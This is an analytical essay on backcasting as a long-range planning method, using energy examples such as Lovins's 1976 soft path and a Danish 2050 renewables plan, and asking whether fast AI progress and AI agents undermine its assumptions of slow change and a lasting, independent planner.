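# Backcasting under transformative AI: the assumptions of slow change and a stable planner

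## How backcasting works and what it assumes

Backcasting is a method of planning towards a distant goal. Its users first describe a future they want, called the end state, and then work backwards to the steps that would connect it to the present. The sequence of steps and events between the present and the end state is the pathway, and the number of years it spans is the planning horizon. The planner, who sets the end state and has to steer the pathway, can be a person, an institution, or a coalition of firms, officials and citizens.

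The method grew up in energy policy in the 1970s and spread to transport, water, food and cities. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, counted 753 papers between 1973 and 2022 with the word in the title, abstract or keywords. (Statisticians also use it, for estimating unknown past values from later known ones. That has nothing to do with planning.)

### The question it answers

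Futures researchers often sort their methods by the question each one answers. Forecasters ask what will happen, and usually answer by extending trends and historical data. This works for fairly stable systems over short periods, as Quist (2007) notes in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, but much less well for unstable systems or longer periods. Exploratory scenarios describe several very different futures that could happen, so that an organisation can check its decisions against them. The oil company Shell made these scenarios famous, and according to Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, they left its planners better prepared than many competitors for the 1973 oil crisis.

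Backcasting starts from the question of how to reach a particular target. It is normative, meaning that it begins with a goal rather than a probability. Kishita and colleagues add that the target must require structural change. If ordinary planning within present institutions would reach it, they don't count the exercise as backcasting. An analyst can also start from a future that people want to avoid and work back to what would prevent it.

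Roadmapping is the method closest to backcasting. Companies and research funders use it to set out which technologies and products must be ready by when. Roadmapping usually starts with both the goal and the broad means of reaching it settled, whereas backcasting leaves the means open. The two methods overlap, though. Kishita and colleagues class roadmapping, like backcasting, as normative, and one of the three backcasting procedures they compare uses roadmaps.

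Practitioners also combine exploratory scenarios with backcasting. Kok (2011) describes workshops on the future of Europe's water that produced four exploratory scenarios and then four backcasting timelines, each set inside one of the scenarios. Each timeline covered what planners could do about water if the conditions around them developed as its scenario described.

### Where the method came from

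The American physicist Amory Lovins supplied the model for backcasting. When he published *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), the United States used about 75 quadrillion BTU of primary energy a year, and most official projections had this growing to between 130 and 170 by 2000. In Lovins's alternative, demand rose to about 95 quadrillion in 2000 and then declined, and small-scale renewable sources met virtually all of it by 2025. The official projections extended the recent past one power station at a time, while Lovins started from the goal and asked "what we must do when in order to get there". He thought that anyone working forward in small increments would never see such a path.

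Erich Jantsch had already written in the 1960s about "normative forecasting", in which planners start by setting a goal for technology, as the Apollo programme did. Lovins called his procedure "backwards-looking analysis". The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave it its lasting name in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which described the method as setting policy goals and then determining how to meet them. His *Futures under glass* (1990) extended the method to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead, and many later researchers have adapted its step-by-step outline.

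In the early studies, analysts did the work and governments were the intended readers. Participation widened in the 1990s, first in the Netherlands, where a government programme for sustainable technology involved companies, researchers, officials and public interest groups. The organisers wanted both fresh ideas and commitment from the people who would have to act on the results. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, published by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, reports, however, that participants at a workshop the agency co-sponsored found that the prominence of stakeholders was still a key difference between approaches.

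### The steps, on a Danish example

Published versions of the method have four to seven steps. Quist compared four versions and reduced them to five steps, in plain words: set the goal, describe the future, work backwards, analyse the route, and put it into practice. *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) applies a similar sequence to the Region of Zealand, seventeen municipalities in eastern Denmark, and its numbers make the sequence easy to follow.

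*Set the goal.* By 2050 the region should run entirely on renewable energy that it produces itself. Damsø and colleagues also ruled out imported biomass, because growing it elsewhere might displace forests or food crops. Constraints like this are as much a part of the goal as the main target, because they also determine which futures count as success.

*Describing the future* takes some knowledge of the present. Zealand used 96 petajoules (PJ) in 2008, with oil as the largest source and coal next. Left unchecked, demand would rise to 187 PJ by 2050, while the region's own renewable resources came to about 129 PJ. The existing trend would miss the goal by a wide margin, which is the situation that calls for a backcast. It took a forecast to show this, so the two methods are less opposed than their names suggest. With strong efficiency measures, demand could fall to 75 PJ. Damsø and colleagues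 then drew up an energy balance for 2050, matching sources to uses. They assigned wind power to electricity first, then manure to biogas and household waste to incineration, and fitted the flexible sources around these. The balance left a surplus of 41.6 PJ of electricity for the neighbouring Capital Region.

The planner then works backwards, asking what must be true just before the end state, what must be true before that, and so on back to the present. Heating is Zealand's largest use of energy, so we use oil boilers as an example, with a made-up lifetime of twenty years. If no oil boiler is to run in 2050, and nobody wants to scrap one early, the last must be installed by 2030. The law that ends their sale has to pass before then, and installers have to learn to fit the replacement before the law takes effect.

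The backwards step gives the method its name, but it is underdeveloped. Only two of the four approaches that Quist compared have a separate backwards step, and neither specifies a technique for it. Geurs and van Wee complain that Robinson's outline, and most existing studies, pay too little attention to the timing of events between the base year and the target year. They added explicit time-paths to their own study of Dutch transport, which aimed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2030. Without time-paths, a backcast can describe 2050 in detail while leaving out almost everything about 2030.

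*Analyse the route.* The planner checks whether the pathway is physically, technically, economically and politically feasible, and what side effects it has. In Zealand the whole plan depends on the efficiency measures. Without them, demand exceeds the local supply by 58 PJ, a gap that no arrangement of biogas plants can close. Because the 2050 system produces more heat and electricity than the region needs, Damsø and colleagues could give up some efficiency for flexibility, for instance by recycling waste instead of burning it. If the route fails the check, the planner goes back and changes the pathway or the end state.

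*Put it into practice.* Quist treats this as a separate step because results don't automatically become policy. One European project on sustainable households left it out of its method as too difficult. It would be difficult in Zealand because the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan.

### A plan to follow, or a way to widen the options

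People use a finished backcast in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some treat it as a plan to follow. Vergragt and Van der Wel, two Dutch researchers whom Quist quotes, wrote in 1998 that backcasting implies "an operational plan for the present". The last steps in the Dutch technology programme, for example, were to sign cooperation agreements and implement a research agenda. The Swedish organisation The Natural Step took a version of the method into companies such as Ikea and the carpet maker Interface, where employees helped turn the vision into strategy. A backcast used as a plan succeeds if people take the steps and the goal comes closer.

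Others use backcasting to widen the range of options that people consider. Robinson wanted to compare how feasible different energy futures were and what each would mean for society and the environment, and he always insisted that he was not producing blueprints. Karl Dreborg, a Swedish futures researcher, went further and argued that people's sense of what is possible or reasonable can be a major obstacle to change. On this view, a picture of a different future is valuable because it broadens that sense, whether or not that future comes about.

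Lovins did some of both. He described the proportions in his curves as illustrative, and told readers that nobody had to commit in the twentieth century to the details of the 2025 energy economy. It was largely enough to ask which of the two curves readers preferred for the next 25 years. But he wanted the United States to choose soon, because money and time spent on one path would gradually close off the other.

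Dreborg argued in *Essence of Backcasting* (1996) that how much a failed prediction should count against a backcast depends on which use its makers had in mind. Dreborg borrowed a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they test them. A chemist, for example, may dream up the structure of a molecule and test it by experiment only later. Dreborg placed the merits of backcasting largely in the context of discovery.

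Geurs and van Wee, who adopt his view, contrast backcasting with forecasting. A forecaster builds a causal model and uses it to compute what follows from the starting conditions. The model can then be proved wrong by what actually happens. A backcaster leaves more room for people's intentions, which no causal model fully predicts. On this view, elaborate theory can even be harmful because it leaves less room for imagination and intuition.

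If Dreborg is right, a backcast is not refuted because its pathway never happened or its dates were wrong. If the Zealand study leads one town council to seriously consider district heating from wind power for the first time, it has done part of its job, even if the region in 2050 looks nothing like the study's energy balance. Criticism of what the method assumes about the pace of change and the planner therefore applies most strongly when someone treats the pathway as a schedule.

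I don't think the defence covers everything, and Dreborg did not claim that it did. He wanted the images of the future thoroughly analysed for feasibility and consequences, and a claim that something is feasible belongs to justification. Whether Zealand has 129 PJ of renewable resources, for example, is a question of fact. A backcast can also fail at discovery. If everybody in the workshop assumes that the world changes as slowly as its power stations do, nobody will suggest the options that depend on faster change.

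### Four assumptions

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its effect, not by a particular system or test score, and the change could be fast or slow. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or programs that it writes and runs. For example, a system is an agent if a utility tells it to keep heating costs down and it then buys power and reschedules the plant all winter without anyone approving each move. A program that estimates tomorrow's heat demand when an engineer asks for it is not an agent. AI could transform an economy purely as a tool that people use, without any agents, and an agent might do something as minor as booking meeting rooms.

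Backcasting, at least when people use it as a plan, relies on four assumptions:

1. Change is slow enough to steer, so that people can notice when events leave the pathway and correct course in time.
2. The planner lasts, in the sense that some person, institution or coalition keeps hold of the goal, and of the means to pursue it, until the end state arrives.
3. Technology is a means and not an actor: people choose it and deploy it, and it pursues no goals of its own along the pathway.
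4. The planner's judgement is independent of the thing planned, so that the technology in question does not shape the planner's view of what is desirable or feasible.

Backcasting traditionally assumes that change is slow and that the planner will last. Lovins also assumed that policy can steer energy demand, since he took future demand to depend mainly on present policy decisions. Backcasters chose horizons of several decades partly because equipment takes that long to replace, and many of their studies are vague about who will act. Both assumptions cause problems even without AI, as when a thirty-year energy plan has to be carried out through several changes of government.

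The other two assumptions become apparent with AI, but energy planners had little reason to write them down. Quist distinguishes four groups with a stake in a backcast, all made up of people: companies, research bodies, government, and public interest groups together with the general public. The design framework that Kishita and colleagues propose places technologies alongside policies, among the things that somebody mobilises to reach the goal. This classification suits a heat pump, but an AI agent may bargain with the utility, and planners can ask an AI system to help draft the heat plan.

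## Why backcasts look decades ahead

Backcasters look far ahead because the systems they usually study change slowly. Robinson's range was 20 to 100 years. Kishita and colleagues mention 40 to 50 years for energy systems, since a society may need that long to replace its energy infrastructure. They call a horizon of 10 to 20 years short-term, 20 to 30 years mid-term and anything longer long-term. The Zealand plan covered 42 years and the Dutch transport study 40.

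Backcasters look decades ahead because equipment wears out slowly and because people think more freely about a time when their present interests and habits no longer bind them.

### Waiting for equipment to wear out

Capital turnover is the gradual replacement of buildings, power plants, machines and other long-lived equipment. If a type of equipment lasts 40 years and its ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of it reaches the end of its life each year. Owners therefore replace 25% of it in 10 years, 75% in 30 and all of it in 40. In general, the share replaced after *t* years is *t* divided by the lifetime, up to 100%.

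New products can improve much faster than the stock in use. According to Lovins, new American cars in 1976 averaged 27% better mileage than 1974 models. If cars last ten years, a year's sales replace a tenth of the fleet. Replacing that tenth with 1976 models would cut total fuel use by only about 2%, even if every car replaced had the average mileage of a 1974 model.

Equipment ages are rarely spread so evenly. In a growing stock, more of the equipment is young, so less of it is due to retire. If yearly installations of the 40-year equipment have long grown by 2% a year, only about 18% of today's units will retire in the next ten years. But about a third of the units in use at the end of the decade will have been installed during it, because owners add to the stock as well as replacing old units. Growth gives a planner more chances to change what people install, although the old equipment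 lasts just as long.

Owners can also scrap equipment early, but the cost rises steeply as the deadline gets closer. Suppose a government wants all the old 40-year equipment gone by 2050. If it bans new sales in 2020, three-quarters of the equipment wears out by the deadline, and owners scrap the remaining quarter with an average of five years of life left. If it bans them in 2030, owners scrap half, with an average of ten years left. The delay doubles both the amount scrapped and the life lost per unit, so the total loss is four times as large.

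Chester (2025), in *Timescales and Investment Dynamics in the Economy (TIDE)*, found a jump of similar size using a much more detailed simulation of the world economy. When he delayed a ban on new carbon-dependent investment from 2020 to 2030, while keeping the 2050 deadline for zero emissions, the value at risk rose from $117 trillion to $557 trillion. His figures include workers' expected earnings as well as buildings and machines. A planner with a long horizon can avoid much of this loss by changing what people buy when their old equipment wears out.

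How long equipment lasts is hard to establish, and the models economists use to study climate policy imply average turnover times anywhere from 10 to 50 years. In *Heterogeneous capital stocks and economic inertia in the US economy*, Chester and Jarvis estimated turnover times using official US data on 3,015 classes of assets from 1947 to 2018. They divided the value of each class's stock by its yearly depreciation, so a stock worth $100 billion that loses $5 billion a year has a turnover time of 20 years.

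They found that the classes fall into three broad groups. The last two columns of the table below apply the even-age arithmetic to their group averages. This is only a rough guide, because turnover time isn't quite the same as service life, especially for assets that last more than 20 years.

| Group of US capital | Average turnover time | Share of capital value | Replaced in 10 years | Replaced in 30 years |
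|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (largely consumer durables) | 7 years | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium (such as factories, power plants and much infrastructure) | 51 years | 57% | 20% | 59% |
| Slow (long-lived real estate, sewers) | 104 years | 13% | 10% | 29% |
| All capital | 45 years | 100% | 42% | 67% |

The whole economy replaces its goods and buildings faster at first, and then more slowly, than it would if everything lasted 40 years. Much of the early replacement is of household goods, so a planner who extrapolated from the first ten years would badly underestimate how long it takes to replace the buildings.

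The average lifetime of capital depends on how it is calculated. It is 44.7 years when weighted by the value of the capital, but Chester and Jarvis got 16.1 years by dividing all American capital by all yearly depreciation. Their figure is lower because short-lived goods account for most of each year's depreciation, though they make up less than a third of the capital. This makes the lower figure a poor guide to when the last coal plant will close.

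Chester and Jarvis also found that the pattern barely changed in 72 years, through almost a dozen recessions and the arrival of computers. Some of this stability comes from the method, because they fitted one turnover time to each asset class for the whole period, and the official depreciation figures already rest on assumed service lives. The result still shows that the mix of short-lived and long-lived assets stayed much the same while the assets themselves changed a great deal.

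### Distance from present interests

Lovins listed some of the reasons people had in 1976 to resist efficient heating. Builders would pay for insulation, while buyers would get the lower bills. Heating engineers earned a fixed percentage of the price of the equipment they installed, so smaller furnaces earned them less. Strong unions opposed schemes that would move jobs from their members to less skilled workers. If a planner asks these people about next year, they will answer with next year's income in mind, but few of them will still be in the same job in forty years.

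The owner of a new power station has decades of revenue to defend and wants rules that protect it. Chester and Jarvis suggest that vested interests, mindsets and regulations may largely serve to protect the returns on past investments. If so, many present interests will end when the equipment is retired, and a backcast with a horizon longer than the equipment's life will look beyond both.

Habits limit people's thinking too. Some Americans in 1976 thought civilisation would be inconceivable on half as much electricity, but Lovins pointed out that the country had used only that much in 1963. He later wrote in an article for Trellis that "policy imagination was stuck" in that period. Similarly, Quist's lecture slides for TU Delft (2007) list, among the conditions for using backcasting, a horizon that is long and "allows strong alternatives".

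This second reason rests mostly on the judgement of people who run backcasting exercises, whereas equipment lifetimes can be estimated from accounts. A distant date also has a drawback. Participants can easily agree on a goal for 2065 when none of them will pay for it, but they go back to defending their old interests as soon as the plan reaches next year's budget.

The two reasons can also support different time horizons. A company whose products last three years doesn't need forty years to replace them, but it might still want its staff to think twenty years ahead so that they consider something other than the next version of the same product. If technology shortened the life of all equipment, there would be much less reason to draw up a forty-year timetable, but still some reason to describe a distant future.

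### What became of the 2025 energy path

Most official projections in 1976 stopped at 2000, but Lovins drew both paths of his backcast to 2025 because he thought 50 years was "long enough for the full implications of change to start to emerge". He expected energy demand to fall after 2000 as people slowly modified or replaced inefficient buildings, machines and cars. He thought converting a whole country's towns to district heating, in which hot water from a shared source heats many buildings, should take 30 to 40 years.

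Lovins seems to have been roughly right about demand. In 2012 RMI, an energy institute he co-founded, reported that the United States was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of energy productivity, and that this closely matched his graph. The report was not independent, and it came 13 years before the path's end date. But demand was the part of the path that most contradicted the official projections.

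He was wrong about supply, or at least the country didn't take his advice. Small-scale renewable sources were supposed to meet virtually all energy needs by 2025. In 2026 RMI's *The Road Not Yet Taken* still argued for that path and described continued dependence on natural gas for heating, cooking and industry. It also reported that forecasts of demand from data centres had revived interest in gas-fired power stations and slowed the closure of coal plants.

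Some of the largest changes were in neither path. Penn State's course page *'Soft' and 'Hard' Energy Paths* notes that the graph of the conventional path missed the boom in shale gas, which displaced much of the coal. Lovins had expected new coal technology to fill in until renewables were ready, while the need for oil and gas shrank. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 99.9% since 1976, according to RMI. Lovins had listed cheap solar cells among the "exotic" technologies that would be convenient but that his path did not need.

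The backcast may still be right about what the country could have chosen, but a long horizon guarantees little. Forty-nine years is close to the average turnover time of the medium group of capital, so owners had a chance to replace most of their power plants and factories once. Many of them bought another plant that burned fossil fuel. A planner can use slow turnover to predict when these decisions will come up, but somebody still has to make each one in the plan's favour.

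### How slow is slow enough

Backcasting needs change to be slow relative to the time between reviews of the plan, so that little changes from one review to the next. The planner then finds a system that still resembles the one in the plan, and can correct a mistake before it has grown large.

Suppose that energy demand grows by 2% a year and the planner reviews the plan every five years. Each review meets a system about 10% larger than the last one did, since 1.02 multiplied by itself five times is 1.104. If the equipment lasts 40 years and installations have long grown at the same 2%, about a sixth of it is new, counting both replacements and additions. Most of the power stations are the ones the planner already knows, and if the plan favoured the wrong technology, most of the replacements are still to come. (The sixth that went wrong will be around for decades, though, which is one reason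 to hold the review at all.)

Suppose the planner expected demand to grow by 2% a year and it actually grew by 3%. After five years, demand is 5% above the plan. The planner can get back to the planned level by holding growth to 1% a year for the next five years. If nobody had checked for twenty years, demand would be almost 22% above the plan, and it would have to shrink by nearly 2% a year to get back within five years. Shrinking demand is a different political task from slowing its growth.

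Energy planning has not always passed this test comfortably. The ten-year American programme that Lovins criticised was based on electricity use growing by 6.5% a year. At that rate, demand would be 37% larger at a review five years later, and a small error in the estimate would matter more. Lowering the assumed rate by one percentage point would have saved about 18% of the programme's total investment of more than a trillion dollars.

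A planner facing faster change can review more often, and adaptive versions of backcasting build on this. At 6.5% annual growth, reviewing every 18 months would again keep the change between reviews to about 10%. This works only if people can act between reviews. A legislature may need two years to pass a heating law, and installers need time to learn new equipment, so beyond some point more frequent reviews only let the planner learn sooner about a problem that nobody can fix yet. A planner can apply the same test to other quantities, including AI capability, by asking how much the quantity changes between reviews and how long a correction takes.

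Backcasting was made for systemic change, so it can sound odd to criticize it for assuming that little changes. Kishita and colleagues reserve it for structural change, and they separate it from prediction partly because prediction needs some stability in the system under study.

But a large change can still be gradual. A planner can turn the energy system of 1976 into one that runs almost entirely on renewables by replacing 2.5% of the equipment every year for 40 years. Lovins wanted to cut energy use per person to perhaps a third or a quarter of its 1976 level by 2040. Even the larger cut, he wrote, would leave a society "instantly recognizable to a visitor from the 1960s". Backcasters expect change that is large but gradual enough for someone to steer.

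Nothing in the definition of backcasting requires gradual change. A group could describe a future that arrives in three years and work back from it. The assumption of gradual change comes from the dates planners set. Someone who sets 2030 as the deadline for Zealand's last new oil boiler has predicted that boilers will still last twenty years and that no replacement will be so much better that owners scrap them sooner. Kishita and colleagues accept that a backcasting study can contain elements of prediction, and a dated pathway usually includes predictions about how long equipment will last.

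## Whether AI outruns a decades-long plan

AI could make a pathway's predictions about how long things take badly wrong. The argument that it will has four steps:

1. AI capability is growing very fast.
2. AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself.
3. Faster research speeds up the whole economy, including its factories, power plants and machines.
4. Changes that planners spread over decades could therefore happen within a few years.

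Even if AI is improving very fast, it may not lead a country to replace its power stations any sooner. The evidence for rapid change is strongest for AI capabilities and weakest for the physical economy.

### How fast capability is growing

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly from software and research, and time skilled people on them or estimate how long they would take. A model's task horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It is unrelated to a backcast's planning horizon. In METR's January 2026 table, the task horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

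The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR puts it at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which suggests that growth has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this with a different method. Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, the kind that work through a problem at length before answering.

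These estimates are less certain than they look. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and by May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also notes that it may measure new models late or skip them.

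A model that fails half the time is not much use to someone who has to rely on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, based on METR's earlier set of tasks. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon drops to 27 minutes.

Real work may be harder for AI than benchmarks are. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's data on its own research tasks in 2026. Over the first seven months of the year, its models worked alone with 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks predicted about four hours for one of OpenAI's models at the time. He concedes that the two sets of tasks differ. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would also leave the doubling time unchanged.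 But July's results were about the same as the seven-month average, which is harder to reconcile with rapid growth. Even so, seven months of data from one company is weak evidence against a trend that goes back to 2019.

Mathematics shows the fastest gains. In July 2025, when Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of research-level problems, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected errors in between that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if errors were that common in Tier 4, a perfect model could still have scored 58% in 2025, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

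AI capability is growing very fast, at least on tasks that people can specify in advance and check afterwards. Many tasks in an energy transition, such as persuading a town council, are not like that.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A note by two METR researchers (2026) points out that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help. Amodei's claim is easy to support in the first, weaker sense, but a few months earlier Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that an AI able to design and develop its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable.

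The best evidence on how much faster research has become dates from 5 November 2026. METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. They found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

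Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. METR therefore gives a wider overall range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details could have become a roadmap for others to go faster. That may well be right, but outsiders still have to take a good deal on trust, and the evidence covers only one company.

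People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are a poor guide. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In a broader survey by METR (2026), the median technical worker said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Experiments have found less benefit. Developers who used AI in early 2025 took 19% longer on their tasks, according to METR (2026). In a later round, the returning developers were an estimated 18% faster, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gain could be larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most may have dropped out of the experiment.

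AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such a process self-sustaining acceleration and works out what it would require. The paper measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

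Their calculation assumes that 1% more research effort eventually makes AI algorithms 1% more efficient, because effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so one extra point takes about 15% more research effort (1 ÷ 0.065). The loop sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

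Cunningham and colleagues compared this with experience using two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero. Between the two releases, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably an overestimate, though they also expect the return per point to be rising.

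Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but a gain of 9% per point is already more than half of the 15% required, so less than a doubling would be enough. Much depends on how much more productive the researchers are. If their true gain were twofold, it would come to about 4% per point, and the loop would have to be more than three times stronger. The twelvefold gain in the October polls would exceed the ninefold threshold if it were accurate, but the staff were rating a newer model, so that gain has to be spread over more points.

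Noah Smith summarizes several arguments on both sides in his Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies, in effect, that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from hopeless to superhuman within a few years. In both, he argues, answers can often be checked, so models can practise on thousands of problems.

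Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration might stall. This could happen if training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on improving the other process. The two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper do not find the evidence for such a bottleneck overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

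A switch to self-amplifying growth would also be hard to foresee. According to a theoretical paper, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the switch depends on the structure of the research process and need not happen at any particular level of capability. More productive research can speed up progress without bringing the switch any closer.

A planner should not wait for this debate to end, because even without a runaway process, research at twice the pace would deliver twenty years of expected AI progress in ten. The more important uncertainty for an energy plan is which capabilities would improve. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely, at first, in narrow capabilities such as coding and mathematics than in the broad ones that raise economic output.

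### From research to factories

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will speed up technological progress in general. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows several hundred times as fast. If AI did 1% as much research as people do today and that amount grew tenfold each year, it would do about as much as all human researchers after two years and about ten times as much after three. They conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

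The made-up growth rate is not outlandish. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), combines the growth in training compute with the improvement in algorithms and gets an effective gain of 12 to 15 times a year. But research won't necessarily speed up at the same rate, because plenty of it involves waiting. For example, engineers who want to know how a heat pump copes with a Danish winter have to test it through one.

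Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar extend the argument to the physical economy in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and factories would build robots that build more factories. They estimate that such a system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. Very small machines might later do so faster.

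If that happened, slow capital turnover would no longer limit how fast a plan could proceed. If a stock of equipment doubles every year, seven-eighths of it is new after three years, even if nobody scraps the old machines. A planner would not have to wait for old power plants to wear out, because they would soon be a small part of the total.

But the system has to copy all of itself, including its mines, its power supply and the permits for both. Suppose converting a region's heating takes one year of design and nineteen years of installation. If AI cuts the design to a week, the job still takes just over nineteen years. Davidson and Hadshar answer that robots would do the installation too. So far, their case rests on modelling what robots could do, whereas the evidence for fast capability growth comes from tests of existing AI systems.

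### Why it may spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into ordinary use. Diffusion can happen only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change their habits.

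Electricity is their main example. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the whole factory and trained workers for the new layout. These changes took about forty years, and better motors would not have shortened that by much.

Recent figures fit this view. On the same US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, both writing in August 2026. Task horizons that doubled every four months would have doubled about twice in that time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to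 raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Smith makes the same point about everyday life in another Noahpinion post, noting that people still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck.

The adoption figure is crude, however, because it counts a firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot the same as a firm that has handed its accounting to AI. Smith also argues that companies adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough, and that the gains in each place then come quickly and soon end. If so, the national average could rise gradually while one industry after another changes abruptly.

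Power and chips also limit AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, but this growth requires sites, electricity and money. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI research might eventually need more money than the economy can supply. METR, however, saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

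Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence about the physical economy over the next five or ten years. But their historical cases all involve tools that people had to learn to use, so those cases may be a weaker guide to AI agents that can do some of the adapting themselves.

### What a five-year review would find

In the energy example, demand grew by only about 10% between five-year reviews, so the planner could correct mistakes in time. AI capability grows far too fast for five-year reviews. If task horizons double every four months, roughly METR's estimate for the period since 2023, they double 15 times in five years and grow about 33,000-fold. If they double every seven months, METR's original estimate, they double 8.6 times and grow about 380-fold. To keep growth between reviews to 10%, the planner would have to review the plan every 17 days at the faster rate, or every 29 days at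 the slower one.

More frequent reviews would not help much, because corrections take too long. CFG points out that the European Union needed more than three years to pass its AI Act. That is enough time for five doublings at the slower rate and nine at the faster. A law based on the abilities of this year's models will be out of date by the time it passes, because nobody will still be using those models, unless the legislature writes it to allow for growth.

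But the doublings measure the length of tasks, not how much society changes. Fifteen doublings in five years would multiply Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes by about 33,000, giving a task of about 175,000 hours, or 87 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody has a test for such a task, and METR's measurements already become unreliable above 16 hours. Over the same five years, a town in Zealand would replace only a quarter of its oil boilers if they last twenty years.

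### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

A backcast usually has an end date, and a planner who expects transformative AI might want to set that date before or after the AI arrives. Forecasters disagree far too much about when it will arrive for the planner to do this.

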